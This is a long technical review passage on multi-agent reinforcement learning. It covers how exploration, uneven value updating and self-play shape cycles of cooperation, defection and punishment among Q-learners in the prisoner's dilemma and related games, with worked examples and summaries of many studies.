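The change at the critical exploration rate is abrupt. In the game used here, the paper's formula has both agents preferring cooperation 97 per cent of the time at ε = 0.1 and 85 per cent at ε = 0.3. The share is still one half just below ε = 0.42, but zero above it. An experimenter who raised exploration slightly could therefore see alternating peace and war turn into permanent war, even though neither agent's learning rule had changed.

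Some starting values lead to permanent defection even below the critical rate. The formula describes an idealised system in which the cycle shrinks to a single point, where the two values are tied. Real learners move in discrete steps and keep circling that point. When the agents start with different values, the system is chaotic. Banchio and Mantegazza ran it twice from almost the same start, and the distance between the runs grew by 20 orders of magnitude. Even so, a plotted run spent over 90 per cent of its time with each agent's two values nearly equal, so the symmetric analysis seems a fair guide to average behaviour.

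The paper also argues that the outcomes are indistinguishable from those of a market where firms see each other's conduct imperfectly and sustain collusion by punishing suspected cheats. If so, even a very long log of prices or moves could not show whether any agent was punishing another. Details of the algorithm could show this, starting with whether it receives the other side's moves at all. One way to test for retaliation is to hide those moves from agents that normally see them.

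### Equal updating ends the peace as well as the war

If uneven updating causes the cycle, then updating all of a learner's values at the same speed should remove it. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that it does in any game where one action is best whatever the others do. With even updating, any learner in the broad class they study learns that action.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose that after every round the agent also works out what its other action would have earned against the same move, and updates both values. Defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating, and the discounted term is the same for both actions. If G is the value of defecting minus the value of cooperating, each round changes it by

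G ← G + α(1 − G).

G therefore approaches 1, whatever the partner does. If α = 0.1 and cooperating starts one point ahead, defecting overtakes it after seven rounds and stays ahead.

Correcting the agents' errors ends the cycle, but by making mutual defection permanent, because the outdated values kept returning the agents to cooperation. In a misperception spiral, by contrast, better information should reduce the conflict. This also shows that removing the artefact need not improve the outcome. Banchio and Mantegazza welcome the result because their main concern is firms whose algorithms keep prices high, and customers benefit from a price war. A designer who wanted the agents to cooperate would have lost most of the cooperation.

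### How far the equations can be trusted

Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the approximation used by Wunder and colleagues is inconsistent with an earlier one in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning with ε-greedy Exploration*, by Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009), and that both depend on the particular algorithm. Most such work also neglects the points where two values tie, which are central. Banchio and Mantegazza credit Wunder and colleagues with noticing these points but object that the group then resorted to simulation. Banchio and Mantegazza's own method plays the game at the ticks of a random clock, speeds the clock up and shrinks each update to match. They prove that the learners' values then approach the solution of their equations, and they treat the ties separately.

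The objection applies more to the derivation than to the finding. In both earlier papers, an action's value changes in proportion to how often the agent plays it, which produces the cycle. The cycle also appears when the Q-learning algorithm runs without approximation.

Gomes and Kowalczyk did report a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents settled on defection. They set ε at 0.4, gave a lone defector 5 points and started the values at 0 and 1. Their result fits the later formula from Wunder and colleagues, which, with those settings, makes mutual defection self-sustaining when the values are below about 2.2. The agents therefore began in the region where cooperation does not recover.

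### Cooperation that breaks down after two million rounds

The cycles might still be specific to ε-greedy exploration, where an agent's behaviour changes abruptly when one action's value overtakes another's. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied memoryless agents that use a smoother rule called Boltzmann exploration. Under this rule, the probability of an action rises gradually with its value, and a parameter called the temperature sets how gradually. At temperature 1, an agent that values defecting 1 point above cooperating still cooperates 27 per cent of the time.

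A lone defector gets 5 points in their game. In one run, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount of 0.8, the agents began by cooperating with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They soon seemed to settle on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million steps and then broke down. After a long lopsided phase, the agents began to oscillate and never stopped. Another pair, starting at 0.5 and 0.48, began to oscillate after about 70,000 steps. These are single runs and the timing varies, but an experimenter who stopped the first one after a million steps would have reported stable cooperation. One who saw the breakdown might have looked for a provocation, although there was none.

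The oscillations occur because an agent's value for an action it seldom takes is slow to update. Suppose B mostly defects. Its value for defecting is up to date, but its value for cooperating is too low and rises slowly. As that value rises, B cooperates more, and A's rewards improve. A's value for defecting rises first, so A switches to defecting. This cuts B's rewards and closes the remaining gap between B's values, so B cooperates much more. The roles are now reversed, and the process repeats. In a log, the agents would seem to take turns exploiting each other in retaliation.

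Whether the oscillations last depends on the discount. At temperature 1, they die out when the discount is below about 0.75, and each agent ends up cooperating about 23 per cent of the time. Above that, they persist from nearly all starting points. The discount matters because it magnifies the effect of the partner's behaviour, even though in a game with one state the future is the same whichever action the agent chooses. At a discount of 0.8, a lasting gain of 1 point a round eventually raises the values of both actions by 5, while the difference between them stays small. A lag in updating one value can therefore more easily change which action the agent prefers.

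Earlier models of Boltzmann learners predicted that the agents would settle within a few hundred steps. Goll and colleagues attribute this mistake to a hidden assumption that all values update in every round, a condition that removes spontaneous coupling. They report that Kaisers and Tuyls noticed the mismatch in 2010 and changed the algorithm to fit the model by raising the learning rate for actions that the agent rarely plays. Results from two exploration rules and two sets of payoffs suggest the same cause, so uneven updating looks like a general hazard of memoryless Q-learning.

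### When people choose the exploration rates

In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026), two people set the exploration rates instead of the experimenter. Each chooses the rate for their own memoryless ε-greedy learner and receives the learner's long-run average points. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium, meaning a pair of rates where neither person would gain by changing only their own, both earn more than they would from mutual defection.

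The proof considers the case where one agent, A, never explores and the other, B, does. Eventually B defects many times in a row, and A's value for cooperating falls below the value of permanent mutual defection. A never cooperates again, so that value cannot rise. B then learns to defect too, except when it explores. If B explores at a rate of 0.1, A averages 1.15 points in the game used here and B averages 0.95. If neither agent explores, both average more than 1. A person earning 1 point or less could therefore always do better by turning exploration off, so everyone must earn more than 1 point in any equilibrium.

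From the outside, A looks like a grim-trigger player that has stopped cooperating after too many defections. Conjeaud describes this as a "reactive commitment" to cooperation and compares it to tit-for-tat. The comparison holds for the people who choose the rates, because someone whose learner defects too much will lose the other learner's cooperation, and knowing this may restrain them. It does not hold for the learners, which have no rule for responding to a defection, so people can be deterred even when no agent has learned to punish.

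Conjeaud's simulations of the game with factor g also show why people set exploration rates too high. At g = 1.7, the agent that explores more learns sooner that defecting earns more, and it then defects for a while against a partner that is still cooperating. These one-sided spells become longer and more frequent as the gap between the two exploration rates grows. Both people therefore have a reason to raise their rates, and in the equilibria where they explore at all, they explore more than would maximise their joint earnings. If either sets the rate too high, cooperation disappears. A log of such a pair would seem to show an aggressor and a victim, although the two programs differ only in their exploration rates.

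Conjeaud's simulations showed no detectable spontaneous coupling when g was below 1.4, although the critical-rate formula allows it at any g above 1 if exploration is low enough. The detection method may have missed it, or agents may rarely reach a cooperative cycle that could in principle exist. The game used here has g = 1.5, which is not far above 1.4.

Studies also disagree about very low exploration. Wunder and colleagues concluded that play gets closer to constant cooperation as ε approaches zero. But Conjeaud reports a 2024 proof by Dolgopolov that, for ε-greedy learners in the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection remains stable as exploration vanishes. The results probably differ because they treat chance differently. Wunder and colleagues made each update vanishingly small, which averages out runs of bad luck, while Dolgopolov's proof concerns where rare runs of luck eventually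 leave the agents. With a fixed rate such as 0.1, neither limit applies, and the simulated agents can keep alternating between cooperation and defection for as long as the simulations have been run.

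## Why do policies that learn together chase each other in circles?

The memoryless Q-learners kept cycling because some of their values were out of date. But two agents that know exactly what each action earns and never move at random can still cycle, because whenever one improves its policy, it changes which policy is best for the other.

Each agent updates its policy in a way that would have been right if the others had not changed theirs. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their policies are frozen.

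### The smallest case

Suppose one player picks a number x and tries to make the product xy large, while the other picks y and tries to make it small. At x = 0, y = 0, neither can gain by changing its own number, so this point is an equilibrium. Away from it, each player looks up the direction in which its own score improves fastest (the gradient) and takes a step of size η that way. If both move at the same moment, the updates are

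x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx.

With η = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, y = 0, the players move as follows.

| Step | x | y | Squared distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.99 | −0.2 | 1.0201 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.299 | 1.0303 |
| 63 | 1.37 | 0.01 | 1.87 |

After 63 steps the players have gone round once and are further out than when they began. Squaring the two updates and adding them shows why. The cross terms, +2ηxy and −2ηxy, cancel, which leaves

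new x² + new y² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

At η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 per cent a step and doubles in about 70 steps. Smaller steps slow the drift. At η = 0.01, a full turn takes about 628 steps and adds 3 per cent to the distance, compared with 37 per cent at η = 0.1.

The path drifts outward because the players move simultaneously. If the second player moves after seeing the first player's new number, the quantity x² + ηxy + y² never changes, so the path stays on a fixed ellipse. The players still circle, because in either case the first player follows y and the second moves away from x.

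Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) say in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games* that gradient methods and their variants converge reliably when two agents' interests are exactly opposed. The spiral therefore comes from the plain simultaneous rule, and better rules can prevent it. They add that in games where interests only partly conflict, gradient methods may cycle permanently instead of reaching an equilibrium.

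### The last policy and the average policy

Matching pennies is the same problem with probabilities in place of numbers. Players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins a point if the coins match, and otherwise B does. If A shows heads with probability ½ + x and B with probability ½ + y, A's chance of winning is ½ + 2xy. At the equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. When they take gradient steps simultaneously, their probabilities spiral outward until they reach the limits of 0 and 1, and from then on each player swings between always showing heads and always showing tails.

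Other learning rules behave differently in the same game. Under replicator dynamics, a rule borrowed from evolutionary biology, an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its earnings exceed the agent's average. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, replicator dynamics circles the equilibrium without getting closer or further away, whereas fictitious play converges. Earlier work proved both results, as *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) reports.

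In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the whole record of the other's past moves. When fictitious play converges, this record converges, even if the players keep changing their moves. Suppose both players of matching pennies start with heads, and each repeats its last move when the other's record is tied. Player A then plays like this.

| Rounds | A's move | A's share of heads so far |
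|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Heads | 100% |
| 4–13 | Tails | 23% |
| 14–31 | Heads | 68% |
| 32–57 | Tails | 37% |

A's overall share of heads approaches 50 per cent, but A keeps switching between heads and tails. Its runs of identical moves get longer because a longer record of past moves takes more rounds to outweigh. At round 57, A's average policy is fairly hard to exploit, but its current policy ("play tails") loses every time to an opponent that knows it.

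The same gap appears in the product game. Each update changes x by ηy, so over T steps the average of y equals the total change in x divided by ηT. When the players take turns, x stays bounded, so the average of y shrinks towards zero as T grows, even though the players keep circling. When they update simultaneously, the average doesn't shrink, because the spiral eventually grows faster than T.

Cycling doesn't necessarily reduce the learners' total reward, either. Hussain et al. prove that learners whose average converges can earn more in total than they would at the equilibrium, even though their policies never stop changing.

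### From defection to tit-for-tat and back

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is always the better reply, so there is nothing to chase. A cycle becomes possible when the players choose between rules for a whole match. Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, gives the players three rules for matches of ten rounds. A lone defector gets 5 points in this version and a lone cooperator 0.1, and tit-for-tat pays 0.08 a round for being more complicated. The row player's points per round are:

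| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.92 | 0.83 | 2.92 |

In a large population where everyone always defects, a single tit-for-tat player earns slightly less than the rest, 0.83 against 1. But tit-for-tat players do well when they meet each other, and once they make up about 10 per cent of the population, they earn more than the defectors and spread. When nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators earn 3 against 2.92, because they don't lose any payoff to monitoring their opponents, so they spread. Once cooperators exceed about 44 per cent of the population, a defector earns more than they do, and defection returns.

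The first step of the cycle is the least certain, because tit-for-tat starts at a disadvantage. An infinite population that evolves without mutation settles on defection. In 2005 Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found that finite populations can keep cycling between defection and cooperation, as Galla recounts. In a finite population, chance affects who reproduces, and a run of luck can carry tit-for-tat past its threshold.

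How often the cycle restarts depends on how easily tit-for-tat arises among defectors. Modellers usually set this by assuming that every mutation is equally likely. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced that assumption with other reasonable patterns and found less cooperation. The evolutionary cycle does occur in the models, but how much of it a population spends cooperating depends partly on the mutation pattern assumed.

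### Learners that see too few matches

Galla's own model has two fixed players who learn, rather than a population. Each player keeps a score for each of the three rules. After watching the other's choices in N matches, a player works out what each rule would have earned on average against those choices. The player then reduces each rule's old score by a fraction and adds that average. The higher a rule's score, the more likely the player is to choose it.

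If N is very large, each player sees the other's true mixture of rules, and chance plays no part. With very little fading, both players end up close to permanent defection. With somewhat more fading, they can still end up there, but they can also settle into a lasting cycle. With still more fading, a steady mixture of mostly the two cooperative rules replaces the cycle. The players approach this mixture in swings that get smaller over time.

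At N = 10, the swings around that steady mixture never die out. Each player estimates the other's mixture from ten matches, so the estimate is always slightly off. Each error pushes the pair away from the steady mixture, and the next error arrives while they are still swinging back. Without these errors, the pair would settle. The swings shrink with the square root of N, so halving them takes four times as many observations.

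These errors didn't keep the players in conflict for long. In the settings for which Galla plotted different sample sizes, average play over time was close to tit-for-tat, and unconditional defection was rare.

### How exploration damps the chase

Exploration set off the echoes between tit-for-tat players, but it can damp the cycles of policies that are still changing. In the product game, suppose each player is also pulled towards zero with strength 0.1, so that x changes by η(y − 0.1x) and y by −η(x + 0.1y). At η = 0.1, the squared distance from zero is then multiplied by 0.99² + 0.01 = 0.9901 each step, so it halves in 70 steps instead of doubling.

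In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the pull comes from a bonus for keeping the probabilities of the actions close to even. An exploration weight sets the size of the bonus. With two actions, the agent's preference, measured as the logarithm of the odds, changes at the rate

advantage of the action − exploration weight × current preference.

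With the bonus, a policy's preference for an action therefore fades unless that action keeps yielding more reward than the others. Without it, the policy can still favor an action whose advantage ended long ago.

Geng and colleagues first prove that, at a weight of zero, learning can stretch a set of possible starting policies in one direction and squeeze it in another, but a weighted measure of the set's volume stays constant. The set can't shrink to a point, so no equilibrium at which every action keeps some probability can attract the policies around it. Extreme policies such as constant defection still can. With a positive weight, the set can shrink, and an equilibrium is stable exactly when the weight exceeds the rate at which small deviations would otherwise grow.

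They tested this in a version of matching pennies with two states. Matching coins reward the first player in one state and the second player in the other, and the state switches whenever the first player shows heads. Without exploration, the players' policies moved in closed loops when they ignored future rewards. With a discount of 0.95 and still no exploration, the policies moved chaotically, and runs whose starting probabilities each differed by 0.001 drifted far apart. With the same discount and an exploration weight of 0.1, all ten plotted runs spiralled in to equal probabilities of heads and tails for both players.

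The second experiment was a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection ruins the environment. While the environment is intact, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator loses 1. Once the environment is ruined, both players get 0 whatever they do. It has a 5 per cent chance of recovering each round, so recovery takes 20 rounds on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation holds once established, but so does defection, because a player who cooperates with a constant defector loses a point and the environment is ruined anyway.

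| Exploration weight | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cooperation from about half of the starting policies, defection from the rest |
| 1.5 | Cooperation from every starting policy tested |
| 3 and 5.5 | Exploration begins to undermine cooperation |

The paper's formulas show how a heavier weight removes the defection trap. Near mutual defection, defecting is worth about 1 point more than cooperating. At a weight of 0.5, agents with that advantage still cooperate about 12 per cent of the time, which is too rare to change anything. At 1.5, they cooperate about 34 per cent of the time. This keeps the environment intact often enough to reduce the advantage of defecting, so they cooperate more. Once they cooperate more than about 48 per cent of the time, cooperating becomes the better choice. Too heavy a weight also weakens cooperation. At 5.5, the formulas give only one outcome, in which the agents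 cooperate 51 per cent of the time.

Hussain and his co-authors show that, under a similar learning rule, enough exploration brings the learners to a single equilibrium in any game. The weight on exploration is sufficient if it exceeds the largest change in payoff that one agent can cause another, multiplied by the number of other agents. In the single-round game used here, that means a weight above 3, at which the agents would cooperate 42 per cent of the time, close to random choice. Less exploration is often enough, but in their experiments, too, joint payoffs fell in some games as exploration forced the learners to settle.

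Li and colleagues object that this kind of exploration slows learning and makes it noisier. Instead, they pull the agents towards a rough solution of the game worked out in advance. A very weak pull was enough to stop the cycling in their example, but a stronger one left the agents closer to the rough solution than to the true equilibrium.

The fading in Galla's model enters the equations in the same form as this exploration bonus, so the two results can be compared. In that model, raising the fading from zero first turned steady defection into a cycle, then damped the cycle. Exploration damps a cycle that is already under way, but it can also start one by making a fixed policy change.

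### Why the same randomness harms tit-for-tat players

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that a 5 per cent slip rate leaves two tit-for-tat players cooperating in only a quarter of rounds. One difference is that tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so it answers a stray defection with another. The policies studied by Geng and colleagues depend on the state of the environment and ignore the partner's last move, so their agents cannot retaliate in this way.

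The two effects also work on different timescales. A random move causes harm in the rounds that follow, whether or not anyone is learning. The damping acts on the policy over many updates and stops when learning stops. Random moves therefore still harm two tit-for-tat players whose policies are frozen, but provide no damping.

The kind of exploration matters just as much. Under the bonus, agents take an action less often the more it reduces their future earnings. Once both agents cooperate in the game with the fragile environment, a defection loses about 24 points in future earnings. With a bonus weight of 1.5, the formulas then give roughly one defection every eight million rounds. Under ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, each agent would still defect by accident in 5 per cent of rounds, however large the loss. An intact environment would last about ten rounds and a ruined one twenty, so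 the environment would be ruined two thirds of the time even if both agents always meant to cooperate. A claim that exploration promotes cooperation should therefore specify the exploration rule.

The stabilising results also assume that the agents' values are up to date. In the matching-pennies simulations without exploration, the learning rate for values was 100,000 times the learning rate for policies. Hussain and his co-authors use an equation in which every action's value responds immediately. Both setups remove the lag that kept the memoryless Q-learners oscillating, so neither result shows that exploration would have stabilised them.

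### Training against old opponents

Policies can also chase each other in self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Self-play has produced very strong players of chess, Go and StarCraft II. But if strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, a program can keep beating its latest opponent without getting better overall. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) describe in *DiffFP* how policies overfit to recent opponents and neglect earlier ones, which lets an abandoned strategy work again.

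The usual remedy is to store past policies and train against them too. This is fictitious play with policies in place of moves. After k rounds, each new best reply is added to the average with a weight of 1/(k + 1), so the tenth policy gets a weight of one tenth. The average opponent therefore changes less with each round, and a new policy can't succeed by beating only the latest opponent. Karthikeyan and Pant applied the idea to racing and pursuit-like games and report success rates averaging 30 times those of standard reinforcement learning. Their system also used a more flexible type of policy, so the improvement can't all be attributed to averaging.

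Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Digital Red Queen*. They used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. Each round produced a new champion, evolved to survive against earlier ones. They varied how many earlier champions it had to face and repeated the process from 96 different starting programs.

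They then counted rings of three, in which one champion beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Training against the last ten champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of rings by 77 per cent. A ring shows that a chase is possible, but confirming that training went round it would require comparing saved policies over time. A separate test showed the danger of training against a single opponent. Programs that were each bred against one human-written program could together beat or tie with 96 per cent of 294 human-written programs, but a typical one could do so against only 28 per cent.

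Training against stored opponents is a remedy for cycling in games of pure conflict, where the aim is to be hard to beat. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners can stop cycling but settle on a bad outcome. When Galla's learners forget nothing, they weigh all of the other's past play equally, much as a program trained on every stored opponent does, and they settle on permanent defection. Against an even mixture of the three rules in Galla's table, always defecting earns 2.47 points a round, tit-for-tat 2.22 and always cooperating 2.03.

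### Which of these cycles look like feuds?

In matching pennies, the two players' scores always add up to one point per round, and Core War programs also divide a fixed total. When policies chase each other in such a game, the chase changes who is winning but never leaves both sides worse off. It therefore lacks the mutual harm of a retaliation cycle and is not a breakdown of cooperation.

The cycle through tit-for-tat looks more like a feud, because average payoffs repeatedly fall from about 3 points to about 1 and later recover. But its phases come in the wrong order. Cooperation collapses when the players have become most trusting, because no one is left to punish a defector. It recovers through tit-for-tat, the only one of the three rules that retaliates, so retaliation within matches ends the conflict. In an evolving population, no pair of enemies even lasts through the cycle, since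 most of the individuals who suffered have been replaced by the time cooperation returns.

The fragile environment also produces what looks like a long punishment in a record of points, because one defection brings about twenty rounds of zero payoffs for both agents. A record of moves and states would show that the environment imposed these payoffs and that neither agent could have ended them sooner.

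Galla's sampling cycle is the hardest to classify. A spurious cycle would continue even if the players' estimates were accurate, but this one would die out if each player knew the other's true mixture of rules. It also differs from a misperception spiral, in which the errors lean towards seeing the other player as hostile. In Galla's cycle, the players misjudge what the other does, not why, and they are as likely to think the other too cooperative as too hostile. An experimenter who found that better information calmed two agents would therefore still have to check which way their errors had leaned.

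## Does exploration make agents with memory learn to punish or to forgive?

An agent can punish or forgive only if it knows what its partner did. Suppose each Q-learner sees both players' moves from the last round. Its table then has four rows, one for each possible outcome, and each row holds a value for cooperating and a value for defecting. The agent chooses the move with the higher value, so every table amounts to one of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 pure strategies, six of which matter here.

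| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only I defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Win-shift lose-shift | D | D | D | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |

Once two agents are cooperating, the first four strategies produce the same behavior until one agent defects. The strategies differ only in rows that the agents reach by exploring, so without exploration the agents get no evidence about whether punishing increases their reward.

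Tit-for-tat does badly when agents explore. Suppose B follows tit-for-tat and defects by accident while A cooperates. B copies A's cooperation in the next round, so if A lets the defection pass, both return to 3 points a round. If A also follows tit-for-tat, its payoffs alternate between 4 and 0, starting with 4. Forgiving earns more whenever the discount factor is above one third, so A's learned values shift towards forgiving. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, cite earlier proofs that, with a little exploration, only three of the 16 strategies can be the best reply to themselves: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift.

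More exploration can remove grim trigger too. Against a grim-trigger partner that never acts by accident, cooperating after mutual defection only loses points. But a partner with ε = 0.1 cooperates by accident in 5 per cent of rounds, and if the agent cooperates in the same round, mutual cooperation returns. Once rescaled, one of the two games Barfuss and Meylahn studied differs from the game used here only in giving a lone cooperator 0.6 points instead of 0. In that game, with a discount of 0.99, each attempt at reconciliation loses the agent 0.43 points and gains it 0.82 future points on average, so it learns to keep trying. In the game used here, each attempt loses a full point, and grim trigger survives.

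### When one round of punishment is enough

If neither agent makes errors, an agent that deliberately defects against win-stay lose-shift gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round, after which cooperation resumes. With a discount factor of γ, the later loss is worth 2γ points now, so defecting brings no net gain if γ is at least 1/2.

Exploration raises this requirement, because cooperating no longer guarantees peace and defecting no longer guarantees punishment. For the payoffs used here, Barfuss and Meylahn's formula requires a discount above

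0.5 / (1 − ε)².

The minimum discount factor is 0.62 at ε = 0.1 and 0.78 at ε = 0.2. Above ε = 0.29, no discount factor is high enough. These figures are for agents that allow for their own future exploration when they value the next state. Ordinary Q-learning values the next state as if the agent will take its best action there, and needs a discount factor of about 0.65 at ε = 0.1.

### Why imprecise learning helps

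A strategy that can sustain itself may still be hard to reach. Barfuss and Meylahn tested this with three kinds of learner, all of which explore.

The first kind uses the exact average payoff of each action against the partner's current strategy and switches immediately to the best reply. At most 1.6 per cent of the 256 possible strategy pairs then lead to win-stay lose-shift. The second kind also uses exact averages but adjusts its values gradually. It was run from 250 random starting tables with a discount of 0.99. When the learning rate and ε were both below about 0.1, up to 40–50 per cent of runs reached win-stay lose-shift. With higher rates, more than half the runs ended in permanent defection.

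The third kind estimates the averages from a limited batch of rounds, 2,048 or 4,096 depending on the game. With ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.3, the share of 1,000 runs in win-stay lose-shift rose above 80 per cent. So the extra cooperation came from sampling error, in addition to any effect of exploration. An unrepresentative batch can push one estimated value above another and make the agents switch strategies. The shares of always defect and grim trigger rose at first and then fell, while the share of win-stay lose-shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesise that it is harder to move agents away from win-stay lose-shift.

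They also varied ε. At 0.3 there was little cooperation, and at 0.03 the agents took longer to learn it.

### How firmly the values hold a strategy in place

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, turned that hypothesis into a prediction. When exploration and learning never stop, the agents keep moving between strategies, so the useful measure is the share of time they spend in each. Meylahn and Schäfer reason that agents leave a strategy when chance reverses the order of the two values in some row. This is most likely in the row with the smallest gap between its values.

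With the payoffs used here, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the smallest gap under win-stay lose-shift is in the row for mutual cooperation, where cooperating is worth only 0.38 points more than defecting. Under always defect, defecting is worth 1 point more in every row. Permanent defection is therefore harder to leave than win-stay lose-shift, and a higher discount factor doesn't change that. Their rule predicts that defection will dominate this game at any discount factor.

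This result differs from the 80 per cent because the payoffs differ. Here a lone cooperator gets 0.6 points, so an agent loses less by trying cooperation against a defector, and the gap that protects always defect shrinks to 0.43. With a discount of 0.99, the gap that protects win-stay lose-shift is 0.57, so the 0.6 points are enough to change which strategy lasts.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting tables for each and 200 million rounds per run. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and giving the same answer every time earns at most 0.5. The rule scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting the same for mutual cooperation. They conclude that it marks where defection stops dominating, not where full cooperation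 begins. Its accuracy also declined as the discount factor rose towards 0.85, the highest they tried, so its prediction at 0.99 is an extrapolation. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared at any setting.

### A punishment that nobody learned

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two agents can move from permanent defection to win-stay lose-shift without exploring. The agents share a Q-table, and its starting values must be optimistic, meaning higher than the agents' current behaviour can earn.

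In one example, γ = 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. In the row for mutual defection, the initial values are 15 for cooperating and 20 for defecting. In the row for mutual cooperation, they are 25 and 26. Defecting also has the higher value in the other two rows, so the agents begin by always defecting.

| Round | Both agents | Effect on the shared table |
|---|---|---|
| 1–69 | Defect | After mutual defection, the value of defecting falls from 20 to just under 15 |
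| 70 | Cooperate | After mutual defection, the value of cooperating rises to 16.1 |
| 71 | Defect | After mutual cooperation, the value of defecting falls from 26 to 24.95, below the 25 for cooperating |
| 72 onwards | Cooperate | After mutual cooperation, the value of cooperating rises towards 30 |

The agents first learn that defection is worth less than they had estimated, because its long-run value can never exceed 10. They then use win-shift lose-shift for two rounds and end with win-stay lose-shift.

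Agents that share a table and don't explore always make the same move, so neither ever defects alone and the two rows that prescribe punishment never change. An experimenter who forced a defection would see one round of retaliation followed by forgiveness. This retaliation is left over from the starting table, though it looks as if the agents learned to deter cheating.

The guarantee is weaker with exploration, which the paper measures by ε, the chance that an agent takes the action it values less. If ε and the learning rate are small enough, the agents very probably reach either win-stay lose-shift or win-shift lose-shift. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, cooperation failed completely at ε = 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a neural network against a copy of itself while reducing exploration, and it too learned win-stay lose-shift. They name the shared table as the main limitation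 of their proof, because separate learners can diverge from each other.

### What people do instead

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from Düsseldorf, studies Q-learners and people playing the same repeated games. Each Q-learner had its own table and trained with one partner while exploration decayed to zero. Training normally ended once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs per setting. They read each Q-learner's strategy directly from its table but estimated people's strategies from their moves.

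The game nearest to the one used here pays 40 each for mutual cooperation, 25 each for mutual defection, and 50 to a lone defector against 12 to the cooperator. With a discount of 0.9, the strategies were:

| Strategy | Q-learners | People |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43% | 5% |
| Tit-for-tat (for people, including variants with longer memory) | 7% | 53% |
| Grim trigger (likewise) | 0% | 30% |
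| Win-stay lose-shift | 18% | none |
| Win-shift lose-shift | 7% | none |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 3% |
| Other | 18% | 9% |

People cooperated in 80 per cent of rounds and Q-learners in 39 per cent. The people mostly punished by copying a defection or by refusing to cooperate again, while the Q-learners that punished mostly did so for one round.

When the payoff for mutual cooperation was 48, win-shift lose-shift became the most common strategy among Q-learners, at 56 per cent. Two agents using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so a log shows cooperation breaking down every second round although neither agent provoked the other. Either agent could do better by defecting again after mutual defection, since it would get 50 instead of 48 while its partner cooperates, and mutual defection would still follow. Agents don't do this because their estimates of what follows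 a lone defection are out of date. When Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration from falling below 5 per cent, the strategy became less common but didn't disappear.

A third game, in which mutual cooperation earned only 32 points, gives clearer evidence that fading exploration can preserve unprofitable strategies. A single defection against win-stay lose-shift gains 18 points and loses 7 in the next round, so the punishment can't deter defection at any discount factor. Yet at a discount factor of 0.95, 10 per cent of the Q-learners ended training with win-stay lose-shift. When exploration was spread over a much longer period, so that random choices alone covered each table entry about 1,000 times instead of 20, 92 per cent of the learners always defected. Kasberger and colleagues count win-stay lose-shift as an equilibrium in this game, but this arithmetic shows that it isn't one, as the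 longer exploration had revealed.

In a further test, Q-learners trained in groups of ten and changed partners after each match, as the people had. Both shift strategies vanished, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, though cooperation stayed below 10 per cent in most settings. Part of the change may come from the longer training that larger groups needed, but whether a Q-learner forgives clearly depends on how it is trained.

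### Nine hundred agents with one policy

The strongest evidence against exploration comes from Weng and Lee (2026), *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 900 agents on a grid, and each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. A single neural network chose each agent's move from the last moves of that agent and its neighbours, and it learned from all the agents' experience. The agents used Boltzmann exploration, with a temperature that fell over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then froze the network and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps.

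Cooperation fell steadily as Weng and Lee raised the temperature in training. In the experiments where they looked inside the network, they used the same payoffs as Barfuss and Meylahn's second game, in which most pairs of learners came to cooperate, so the payoffs don't explain the decline.

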